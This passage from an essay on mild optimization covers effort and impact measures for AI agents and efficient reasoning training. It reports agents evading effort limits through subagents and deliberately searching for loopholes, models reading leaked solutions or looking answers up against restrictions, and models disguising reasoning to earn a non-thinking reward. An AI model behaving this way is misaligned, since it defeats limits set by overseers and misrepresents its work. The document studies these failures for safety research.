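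Minimizing effort makes the problem somewhat worse, because precautions take effort. A careful painter masks the windows, puts down a sheet, and asks which car the customer meant. None of these steps makes it more likely that some car ends up pink, so an agent that minimizes effort systematically leaves them out, whereas a satisficer might include them by chance.

The cost can prevent this even if it measures harm inaccurately. A success-constrained agent goes back to B if the cost includes more than 0.1 for the harm in plan E, and a priced agent with a price of 100 does so if it includes more than 1.1. If the true harm is 1,000, including 1% of it in the cost is enough for both agents.

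Armstrong suggested a test of whether only effort restrains an AI. The designers would give it imaginary destructive powers that took no effort to use, and see whether it used them. An AI that would remove an inconvenient neighbour if doing so took no effort has no objection to harming the neighbour.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Creating a satisficer* (2015), tries to prevent uncounted harm without listing it. One AI designs the satisficer without knowing what the satisficer's goal, u, will be. The designer also wants to reduce another quantity, v, which it doesn't know either. A second AI, which wants to increase v, can veto the design. The designer won't propose a satisficer that raises v, and the second AI won't approve one that lowers it, so the satisficer should leave v roughly unchanged. Since v could be almost anything, this is meant to limit the satisficer's effects in general. The commenter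 jessicata objected that if no candidate for v resembled human values, a satisficer could destroy what people care about without changing any of the candidates. Armstrong replied that killing or disabling people would remove opposition to almost any other goal, and so would affect v. In response, jessicata described a way to offset such changes by letting AIs with opposite goals take over with carefully chosen probabilities.

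### Five measures of effort

The formula also needs a definition of effort, and each obvious candidate covers only part of it.

| Measure | What it tracks | How it can fall while real effort or influence rises |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and electricity that the agent's machines use | The agent sends one message that persuades a thousand people to do the work |
| Money | What the agent pays | It takes paint from a neighbour's garage |
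| Time | How long the task takes | It runs a thousand machines at once |
| Computation | Calculations on the agent's own processors | It stops planning and proceeds by trial and error, or uses other people's computers |
| Number of actions | Separate steps the agent takes | It takes one step, which is to start a program that does everything else |

Time is probably the worst of the five measures to use alone. The other measures can leave out resources, but minimizing time gives the agent a reason to acquire more of them. Counting actions is nearly as bad, because the result depends on what the designer treats as one action. An advantage of money is that other people set the prices. In a fair market, the agent pays for labour, fuel and paint in proportion to what they are worth, so money covers many things as long as the agent pays for what it uses.

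The weakness of counting computation has turned up in practice. Sun and colleagues compared settings on tasks that a model solved at every level of effort. With reasoning switched off, one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, produced no hidden reasoning, so its effort by that measure was zero. But it averaged 21.5 model calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the low setting, and reread a growing record of its own work on each call. The bill was 4.58 times as high. Turning down one kind of effort had increased another kind by more, without any deliberate evasion.

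Adding the measures together closes some of these gaps. Using a thousand machines is quick but takes a lot of energy, and stealing paint costs nothing but takes extra steps. But all five measures count only what the agent uses, not what others use on its behalf. The message that persuades a thousand people is quick, free and simple, so it scores well on every measure in the table.

### Getting someone else to do it

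An agent's lowest-effort plan may therefore be to build or hire another agent, like the person who hated work and created a harder-working mind to do it. Suppose our agent can message a more powerful AI using 0.1 units of effort, and that AI then spends 10,000 units and succeeds with probability 0.999. If the measure counts only the first agent's effort, messaging the AI has a measured cost 4.9 units lower than plan B's. Including about 0.05% of the second AI's effort would be enough to reverse this, but the designer first has to make sure the measure counts that effort at all.

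Armstrong had raised a version of this problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). An agent that needs a certain expected result could get it by rewriting itself as a maximizer, since a maximizer's expected result would be at least as good. If the original plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is the easier way to succeed. One reader replied that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, because modest demands provoke less opposition and are more likely to succeed. Others pointed out that an agent whose expected result is already good enough has no need to change.

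Those replies have some force against a claim about satisficers, which are indifferent among acceptable plans, but an effort minimizer prefers the acceptable plan with the least counted effort. It creates a maximizer if that is the lowest-effort way to reach 0.95, and never does if another plan that reaches 0.95 takes less effort. Opposition matters only if it raises the counted effort or pushes the success probability below 0.95. Minimizing effort therefore makes delegation more predictable than satisficing does, but whether that is good depends on how much effort each plan is counted as taking.

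One response is to limit the AI's subagents, meaning any agents it creates or recruits, but *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) explains why this is difficult. An AI told to achieve something within a fixed number of computer cycles can use some of them to create a subagent with no such limit. It can get around a limit on energy in the same way. Turning off the original AI afterwards achieves little if the subagent continues. Armstrong also asks what would count as a subagent. It could be a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. His best attempt at a definition is a planning intelligence that reacts to events, but an AI could design its helpers not to react in the specified way.

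Under Arbital's proposal, an agent could build a second agent if the second were equally mild, and any harder optimization by the second would count against the first. This is the right principle, but it requires a way to measure optimization. Taylor and colleagues found no clear way to do this, and they saw the need to stop AI systems from outsourcing computation to the physical world as part of the same research problem.

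A cost measure that included everything resulting from the agent's actions would be too broad, though it would spare the designer from defining subagents. The owner of the pink car will drive it for years, and neighbours will talk about it. If these effects counted towards the cost, the agent could reduce it by making sure that nobody saw the car.

#### How AI agents delegate now

Delegating to save money is already routine. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to choose a less powerful model for each coding task and run it as a subagent. He wanted to use fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, on the expensive Claude Fable model. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), which covers the software that surrounds such models, gives an example in which the main agent can start helpers with different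 levels of reasoning effort from its own, so a limit on the main agent's effort need not apply to its helpers.

*History Matters* (2026) models three agents that share a reward, but each has its own cost for doing a task or passing it on. The senior agents have an incentive to hand simple tasks to the others. This is sensible if the others can do them at a lower cost, but an agent that counts only its own cost would hand a task over even when the other agent's cost was higher.

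When the first agent has to pay for help, the option that takes the least effort can depend on whether effort is measured in money or in the first agent's own computation. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes a hired agent that chooses its own model and effort by weighing its share of the task's value against the price of tokens. In the earlier model of effort, with a difficulty k of 1, an agent that does the job itself needs about 3 units to reach 0.95. If it instead hires another agent, can't observe how hard that agent works, and pays it P for a success and nothing for a failure, the hired agent acts as a priced agent with a price of P. To reach 0.95, P has to be 20, for an expected payment of 19. Hiring therefore costs more than six times as much money as doing the job, though it uses almost none of the first agent's own computation.

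*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that minimizing the cost of delegation raises the probability of failure, because reliable agents tend to charge more. A success requirement limits this risk, but the agent will still look for the least reliable helper that keeps its own estimate of the probability of success at 0.95.

Most of these helpers are weaker and cheaper than the agent that uses them, whereas Armstrong worries about the opposite case. In a 2026 discussion titled *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, jemal young wrote that the idea of an AI becoming a maximizer to reduce its uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far", and that models trained to be helpful stop without difficulty. This fairly describes everyday use, but those models don't minimize a cost under a success requirement with full knowledge of their options, so their good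 behaviour is little evidence of how an agent that does would behave. Delegation today does show that the main agent's effort and the total effort can differ, and that users have ordinary reasons to allow this.

### Charging for the search itself

If every measure of effort has loopholes, it would help if the agent didn't look for them. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, argues that penalizing thinking might keep it from looking, even when the penalty is badly specified. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so its designers can include that process in its goal and penalize every further minute of deliberation.

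Kinniment's illustration is a slot machine that prints tickets with random values between 0 and 1. A player can buy as many as they like, at a cost of c each, and then cash in the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth b, the next one beats it with probability 1 − b, and then by (1 − b)/2 on average. Buying another is worthwhile only if

(1 − b)²/2 > c

so the player should stop once b exceeds 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02 per ticket, this means stopping at 0.8, after five tickets on average. With free tickets, the player never stops.

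If each ticket is a plan the agent considers, the agent accepts the first plan above a threshold. It looks like a satisficer, but it is still maximizing the value of its plan minus the cost of thinking. Kinniment suggests that this could make its mildness more stable than a satisficer's, since it has no separate stopping rule that it might want to replace.

A search cost also weakens the incentive to pursue small savings. An agent that already has plan B, at a cost of 5, won't spend 0.01 looking for a plan that saves 0.001. Plan E saves 0.1, so if each look costs 0.01, the agent searches for a similar plan only if it thinks each look has more than a one in ten chance of finding one.

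#### Finding a loophole by accident or on purpose

Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is an escape, such as moving the agent's thinking to a computer that the measure doesn't cover. An agent that examines every plan is certain to find it. The agent that stops at 0.8 accepts about a fifth of ordinary plans, so the first acceptable plan it finds is an escape only about 0.5% of the time. Even a poor measure can therefore make the agent less likely to find a way around it. A reader asked whether the agent would build a copy of itself that isn't penalized for thinking, and Kinniment answered that the argument addresses this kind of gaming. The agent could build such a copy, but a mild search will probably find another acceptable plan first.

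Kinniment also describes how the protection could fail. If every decision carries the same 0.5% chance of escape, the agent has a 39% chance of escaping within 100 decisions and more than a 99% chance within 1,000. After a full escape, thinking takes no effort and the agent goes back to maximizing. A partial escape makes the next one more likely, so the agent could change suddenly from mild to extreme behaviour. If a partial escape cuts the effort of considering a plan from 0.02 to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the chance of accepting an escape doubles to 1%. If the effort falls to 0.00005, the threshold is 0.99 and the chance is 9%.

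These figures assume that the agent comes across escapes by accident. A more serious objection is that it might search for them deliberately, because an escape saves effort on every later decision. In the ticket example, the agent can expect at most 0.8 from each decision after subtracting the effort of its search, compared with nearly 1 if thinking takes no effort. An escape is therefore worth about 0.2 for each decision still to come. Finding one takes 1,000 looks on average, which is effort worth 20. With more than about 100 decisions ahead, an escape is worth more than the effort of finding it, and an agent that understands this will reject good ways to paint the car until it finds one.

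Kinniment could reply that working this out also takes thought, which adds to the agent's cost. But the calculation is short, and an agent may already know the result from training. The argument is most convincing for an agent that makes a few decisions and then shuts down. A thinking cost may also encourage this behavior, because the agent does best to stop computing once further computation is worth less than it costs. But like any priced agent, it might also give up on hard tasks.

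Another difficulty is that in practice the penalty would probably cover the computation needed to carry out a plan as well as to choose it, so it would favour simple plans as well as brief searches. Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents, and presents the idea as a direction for research.

#### Some evidence that less effort means fewer shortcuts

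Taylor and colleagues proposed testing mild optimization in games with deliberate glitches, to see which methods score well without exploiting them. Sun and colleagues ended up with something close to this test, because one of their sets of programming tasks came with a project history that contained the correct solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high.

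This fits Kinniment's prediction that an agent that searches less will find fewer loopholes. But the evidence is indirect, because the users set the effort level and the model faced no penalty for thinking that it could try to escape. The loophole was also a way to complete the task, and reading a solution is much less drastic than a takeover.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the same idea with a formal result about agents whose reward is only a proxy for what people want. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information goes into specifying it. If the designers limit the agent's capabilities enough, the same flawed reward can produce better results than the world would have had without the agent. The designers control that limit, whereas Kinniment's agent sets its own level of effort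 in response to a cost, and can change that level by changing the cost it incurs.

#### Negentropy as the cost

Another reader of Kinniment's post suggested using negentropy as the cost, instead of computing time or energy, and said that this would make the system genuinely bounded. Negentropy measures how far something is from complete disorder. Practically everything that does work uses some of it up, including processors, paint sprayers and people, so a plan can't avoid the cost by switching from one kind of effort to another.

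The agent can still avoid the cost by having a subagent do the work. Armstrong's *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) already listed a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that subagents tend to evade. Choosing a better physical quantity to measure doesn't settle whose use of it counts, and if the measure covers only what the first agent uses, a subagent's use adds nothing to the cost.

*Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem* proposes counting everything that happens in a region instead. The AI would have to keep its local region's rate of producing entropy, or disorder, within a fixed margin of what the rate would have been if it had done nothing. This covers every helper in the region without requiring a definition of "helper". The post conjectures that useful tasks need to produce far less entropy than it would take to cause an existential disaster. That may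 be true of disasters that involve building a great deal of machinery. But the AI could still use a helper outside the region, and some serious harms produce very little entropy at the time. For example, changing the password on a hospital's computer system produces about as much entropy as changing any other password.

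## Reasoning models that save tokens while holding accuracy

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before its answer. Its effort can be measured in tokens, each usually a word or part of one, and the chain can run to many thousands of them. The companies that run these models have good reason to minimize that number. Since 2025, researchers have published many methods that shorten the chain while keeping most of the accuracy. Some penalize length, some set a token budget, and some require a certain success rate.

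### What a token count measures

A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes another round of computation. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) timed a server running Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. With every stopping rule they used, the average time per token stayed within 2% of the average when the model reasoned to the end. A token count is therefore a fair guide to computing time and waiting time, at least for this model on this server.

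Much of the reasoning is unnecessary. Dong and colleagues asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, a school problem about two people's ages, and it reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When they interrupted it after 256 tokens, it gave the wrong answer, 112. When they interrupted it after 512, it gave the right answer, 109. The rest of its reasoning confirmed that answer.

But a count of written tokens leaves out the size of the model, and a larger model uses more computation per token. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) corrects for this by counting two operations per parameter for every token read or written. The count also leaves out text the model has to reread. Checking a model's provisional answer means sending it the reasoning so far, which is free if the server has stored that text but not if a provider charges for it. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, one of Dong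 and colleagues' rules cut Qwen3-32B's token count by 50.6% when reread tokens were not counted. When each reread token counted as a quarter of a written one, the same kind of rule saved nothing.

### A price on length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use reinforcement learning to make a model prefer short correct answers. The model answers each training question several times. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

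1 − α × S((length − average length) / standard deviation)

The average and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question, and S is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number α sets the size of the penalty for length. Because α is below 1, a correct answer of any length scores more than a wrong one.

The reward trades accuracy against length, so the model can still give up some accuracy. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one that is a standard deviation shorter scores 0.946. Shortening answers by that much raises the expected score even if it makes up to 4.9% of the correct answers wrong. The training program also recalculates the average length as answers get shorter, so the model can always gain by writing answers that are shorter than average.

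Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 3,200 maths problems. With α at 0.1, its answers to MATH, a standard set of maths problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its answers to problems from the AIME, a harder competition, shrank from 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 saved 77% of the tokens on GSM8K but only 22% on the AIME, so the proportional savings were largest on the easiest problems.

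Researchers disagree about how much such penalties have to reduce accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance, and attributes this partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss to poor training instead. It cuts length by over 70% with the simplest penalty, cutting off answers that run too long. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) penalizes each extra token more heavily on questions the model usually solves. This halved the average length without a significant loss of accuracy.

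*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that the model was less accurate and wrote longer answers when all answers, rather than only correct ones, could earn the length reward. A short wrong answer could then score about as well as a long correct one, much as lightly penalized crashes made the risky drone route look attractive.

Training can also include a performance requirement. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimizes length subject to a minimum level of performance, and adjusts a penalty weight during training, as the Mars planner did. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses no such weight. It shortens the reasoning as long as the model is about as accurate as a reference model, and switches to restoring accuracy when the model falls behind. Both methods apply the requirement to average performance during training,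 which doesn't guarantee an error rate on the questions users ask later.

### A fixed budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the budget into the question by adding an instruction to think for N tokens. Their model L1-Exact learns from the score

(1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.0003 × |N − length|

Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens carries a penalty of 0.3, whether the answer is too long or too short. This favors answers that reach the target length even when the model could answer with fewer tokens.

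Further training produces L1-Max, which treats N as a maximum and combines this budget with a per-token penalty. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores α × (N − length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer that uses the whole budget scores 0.5, and one that leaves 1,000 tokens unused scores 0.8.

Aggarwal and Welleck started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested budgets from 512 to 3,600 tokens. On maths problems, average length was within about 3% of the target. On kinds of problems outside the training data, such as law school admission questions, the error was 20–40%. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models were 20–25 percentage points more accurate than S1, an earlier method that cuts the model off when its budget runs out. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than a comparable model trained without length targets, and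 L1-Max matched that model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger developer adopting both scoring rules.

*LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of answers instead of the length of each one, so a model can use the tokens it saves on easy questions for hard ones. Neither kind of limit guarantees a particular accuracy.

### A certified error rate

Dong and colleagues start from the error rate. They call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but gets it wrong by stopping early. The operator states what share of all questions the system may lose, and the procedure looks for the cheapest rule that respects this limit:

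1. Collect questions with known answers, let the model reason to the end on each, and record the answer it would give if interrupted at various points.
2. List the candidate rules. Some cut off every question after the same number of tokens. Others stop when a small classifier judges that stopping is safe, based on signs such as the model's confidence and whether its provisional answer has stayed the same.
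3. Take questions that played no part in building the rules, and count how many each candidate loses.
4. Certify a candidate only if a rule whose true loss rate was at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of losing so few. Within each kind of rule, test the most cautious candidate first and stop at the first failure.
5. Use the certified candidate with the lowest average cost, or full reasoning if none is cheaper.

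Suppose the limit is 5% and the test has 500 questions. A candidate can then lose at most 16 of them, or 3.2%. The difference between 3.2% and 5% is a safety margin needed only because the data are limited. With 50,000 questions, a candidate could lose about 4.8% and still pass, so an operator who collects more data will usually get a cheaper system that loses more questions. With fewer than 59 questions, no candidate can pass, even one that loses none.

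Dong and colleagues tested four open models on five sets of questions, in 15 combinations. These are the results for Qwen3-32B with a 5% limit and free rereading:

| Questions | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with the classifier | Tokens saved by the classifier | Tokens saved by a single cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.8% | 93.9% | 50.6% | 33.6% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 93.8% | 91.4% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
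| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 82.3% | 79.6% | 19.2% | 33.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate level) | 63.0% | 62.3% | 19.2% | 4.7% |

On GSM8K, accuracy falls by 2.9 percentage points, which nearly doubles the share of wrong answers, from 3.2% to 6.1%. Neither kind of rule is better in every case. A single cutoff does badly on GPQA-Diamond because some correct answers there come very late, so a cutoff shared by all questions has to be long.

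#### When the questions change

The guarantee holds only if later questions resemble the ones used for the test. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one set of questions and applied them to another, which gave 44 pairs. The share of lost questions exceeded 5% in 18 pairs for the classifier and in 18 for the single cutoff, and reached 45.0% and 50.8%, respectively, in the worst cases.

Most of the failures occurred when a rule certified on questions that need little reasoning was applied to questions that need more. With Qwen3-8B, a classifier certified on GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions in MATH-500. Rules applied in the opposite direction were usually safe but saved less than they could have. Certifying the rules again on the new questions brought average losses below 5% in all 44 pairs.

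An earlier method, from *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), held up better in one such test. It also limits the error rate and minimizes computation, and its limit held when it was calibrated on maths and tested on science, or the reverse. It had trouble when calibrated on questions with short reasoning and tested on those with long reasoning.

An operator may not notice that the limit no longer holds. From the shortened system's answers alone, the operator can't tell which questions the model got wrong because it stopped early, since the answer it would have reached with full reasoning isn't there to compare. Dong and colleagues recommend regularly letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

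#### Choosing the cheapest adequate model

An operator with several models can save money by sending easy questions to a cheap one. On MMLU-Pro, *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing* chose which questions to send to a small model and which to send to a larger one that reasons at length. At the same error rate, this used 12–19% less computation than dividing the questions at random.

But the cheapest system that passes a test may fail on new questions. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies routers, which choose a model to answer each question or decline to answer it. The operator sets a maximum error rate for answered questions and a minimum share of questions to answer. In tests on 19 families of tasks, the cheapest router that met both limits on one sample broke at least one of them on new questions 32% of the time, by an average of about 3 percentage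 points. It fell below the minimum share more often than it exceeded the error limit, so much of the apparent saving came from answering too few questions.

This is the same selection effect that made the lightest steel bar less reliable than estimated. Hu and colleagues reduced the failures to 0.7% by allowing for sampling error and adding a margin of 5 percentage points to both limits. The routers they chose this way cost more to run, and no router qualified in 14% of cases, up from 8%.

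### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from models checking their work less. *AALC* (2025) tracked four behaviors in two models, including verifying results and backtracking from mistakes, and all four became rarer as training shortened the answers. *Leash* (2025), which cut tokens by about 60%, attributes its savings to less summarizing and self-reflection. In an example from *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), the original model checked its work seven more times after first reaching the correct answer, while one trained version did so three times and another not at all.

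Seven checks are probably too many, and accuracy in these tests mostly held up. But a system may be able to meet a success requirement whether it drops a useless check or one that occasionally helps. Suppose checking takes half the tokens and corrects 3 answers in 100. A system that is allowed to miss 5% of its questions can drop the check and use half as many tokens.

Efficiency training doesn't always have this effect. The model in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) took about as many steps as before but made each one shorter, and the share of steps spent on verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1%. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports answers about 42% shorter, with fewer words such as "wait" that signal backtracking, and suggests that the checking now happens inside the model. That is possible, but the number of such words would also fall if the model had stopped checking.

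#### Reasoning under another name

Models can also reason in a part of the output that the scoring rule doesn't count as thinking. Some developers train a model to choose between a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and give a bigger reward for a correct answer in the non-thinking mode. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, examined an early version of one such model, AutoThink, on AIME problems. Its thinking responses averaged 11,976 tokens and its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845. In the non-thinking responses, the model closed its thinking section immediately, which earned the non-thinking label, and then reasoned at length in the answer.

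Gan and colleagues fixed most of this by giving each question its own length limit. A non-thinking answer could be at most twice as long as the average solution the model writes after it finishes reasoning in thinking mode. Anything longer scored worse than a wrong answer. This roughly halved token use compared with the original models, and fewer than 10% of non-thinking answers still contained disguised reasoning.

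A subtler version appears when developers train a model only in its non-thinking mode. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) compared the internal activity of three models in both modes and found a direction that separates the two modes. Training had shifted the non-thinking mode towards the thinking one. When they reversed that shift in nine trained versions, between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain disappeared, which means the models had improved partly by returning to the kind of reasoning that non-thinking mode was supposed to leave out.

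Counting all written tokens would expose AutoThink, but it would miss work that a model passes to a tool or to another model. These experiments mostly used small open models and written questions with short answers, so they are weak evidence about agents that can run programs or search the web. The nearest evidence is that GPT-5.6-luna cost more to run with reasoning switched off.

#### Shortcuts

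A length penalty might also encourage a model to pass the test without doing the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects cheating by cutting a model's reasoning short at various points and checking whether the model can already earn the reward. A model that has found the answer hidden in the question's ID number, for example, needs hardly any reasoning, so a length penalty would favour this shortcut over an honest solution. A certified stopping rule would also favour it if the test questions contained the leaked answers too, because the rule would certify stopping almost at once.

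By contrast, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that gpt-5-mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort went up, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding about models that looked up solutions. A model that reasons less may find fewer shortcuts, as Kinniment predicted, but over thousands of training tasks, a length penalty would reward any it did find.

No one seems to have directly tested which effect is stronger. A simple test would be to train two copies of a model on tasks with a known loophole, with a length penalty for only one of them.

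### Giving up on hard questions

A requirement on average accuracy lets a system give up on a small group of questions. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. Full reasoning takes 1,000 tokens on an easy question and is right 98% of the time, and it takes 10,000 tokens on a hard one and is right 70% of the time. A brief answer takes 500 tokens and is right on 93% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. The operator allows average accuracy to fall by 5 percentage points.

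| Requirement | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning on everything | 98% | 70% | 95.2% | 1,900 |
| Average accuracy may fall by 5 points | 98% | 20% | 90.2% | 950 |
| Accuracy in each group may fall by 5 points | 93% | 65% | 90.2% | 1,355 |

When the requirement applies only to average accuracy, the policy that uses the fewest tokens is to answer every hard question briefly. This saves 19,000 tokens for each correct answer lost, compared with 10,000 for answering easy questions briefly. Total token use falls by 50%, but only people with hard questions get fewer correct answers. Setting a separate requirement for each group keeps average accuracy the same but reduces the saving to 29%.

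A nearly unchanged average can also hide large changes in which questions a model gets right. Dong and colleagues tested AdaptThink, a model trained to skip reasoning on easy questions. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 56.7%, 1 point below the original model's. But answers to 9.5% of all the questions went from right to wrong, so about 8.5% must have gone from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two attempts.

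Shortening the reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy on the hardest questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) grouped questions by how often the original model solved them. Training with a length reward made little difference to accuracy on the questions the original model usually failed. On questions it had solved between a quarter and half of the time, accuracy improved as the reasoning got shorter, because longer reasoning often led the model away from a correct answer.

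Much of the saving comes from questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. On MMLU-Pro, a single cutoff cut R1-Llama-8B's token use by 30.2%, and about two thirds of that reduction came from the 40% of questions the model failed even with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues trained their classifier to treat stopping on such questions as safe. When they trained it to stop only on correct answers, its saving for this model fell from 23.9% to 7.6%.

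Wang and colleagues' system stops when the model is confident enough, and gives up when the model's confidence isn't rising fast enough to suggest that it will solve the problem. This saved many tokens on question sets where at least half the questions were too hard for the model. An agent required to reach a set probability of success could otherwise use unlimited tokens on hopeless tasks, so giving up is sensible as long as the system tells the user that it has done so.

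#### Requirements for each group

*PAC Reasoning* (2025) switches between a thinking and a non-thinking model and limits the average performance lost by using the non-thinking one. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate limit for each group of questions, such as each branch of maths or each size of puzzle. The results below are for a pair of Qwen3-4B models, with switching based on the non-thinking model's token probabilities.

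| Questions | Limit on error | Groups' excess error with an average limit | Tokens saved with an average limit | Tokens saved with group limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5% | 1.0 points | 56.9% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 8% | 10.3 points | 27.7% | 10.9% |
| GPQA | 15% | 0.3 points | 8.7% | 13.8% |

Separate limits for each group removed the excess in all three cases. They usually reduced the saving, but not always, because a separate limit can let a system save more on groups where the average rule was too cautious. In ZebraLogic, the largest puzzles were among those that had exceeded the limit, as expected if the system was saving effort on hard puzzles.

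A guarantee for each group protects only the groups that someone has defined. Among the largest puzzles, the system can still give up on the hardest ones. Smaller groups help, but each needs its own test questions, at least 59 for a limit of 5% under Dong and colleagues' procedure. When no groups are available, Huang and colleagues group questions by the non-thinking model's uncertainty, which won't help with a type of question that the model is confidently wrong about. A guarantee for every single question is possible only if the system uses the thinking model almost everywhere, which saves almost nothing.

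## Painting one car with the least impact

The tokens, energy or money an agent uses don't measure how much it changes the world. Some AI safety researchers would therefore define the cost as the agent's effect on the world. An agent asked to paint one car pink would look at the plans that are likely enough to work and pick the one that affects the rest of the world least.

Arbital's article *low impact* explains why designers might want an AI to minimize its impact. A list of harms to avoid depends on everything people care about, and one omission could be disastrous. "Change as little as possible" might be a much simpler idea that designers could teach an AI with a manageable amount of training. Spraying the car in the street takes less effort than using a ventilated booth, but it changes more, so a good impact measure would rule it out even if nobody had thought about fumes.

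### Choosing a baseline

An impact measure needs a baseline, which is the state of the world that it compares the agent's results with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write d for the deviation from the baseline and subtract it from the agent's reward:

reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn a large reward any other way, but it walks around a vase on the shortest path. This agent trades reward against impact, but an agent that must reach a set probability of success with the least impact needs a baseline just as much.

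The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, but an agent with this baseline can interfere with changes it didn't cause. In a simulated restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the world could not return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, but it misbehaves in a different test, where it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the penalty continues as long as the rescued vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

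The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the planner simulates what happens after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases.

This still works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The stepwise baseline also discourages cleaning up. An agent that has accidentally spilled paint receives no further penalty for leaving it there, but may be penalized for wiping it up.

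Handing control to a person might be a better default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as a baseline. The baseline is meant for judging an agent's performance, but a designer could use the same idea to measure impact.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let R(s; x) be the reachability of state x from state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually somewhere in between if getting there takes time. If s is the current state, s′ the baseline and N the number of possible states, relative reachability is

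d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x, so d is the average loss of reachability. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

Suppose the world consists of a car, which is pink or not, and ten vases, each whole or broken. Neither painting nor breaking can be undone, and reachability is 1 for any state the agent can ever reach. Painting the car makes half of the states unreachable, so the task alone scores 0.5. Breaking one vase on the way raises the score to 0.75, breaking two raises it to 0.875, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.9995. Under this measure, the agent has a strong reason to spare the first vase but almost none to spare the tenth once nine are broken.

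Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. That would help, but the measure would then depend on human values, which an impact measure was supposed to avoid. The exact calculation is also impractical outside toy worlds, because it compares every pair of states. Ten vases and a car give about four million pairs, and each additional vase quadruples that number.

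### Attainable utility preservation

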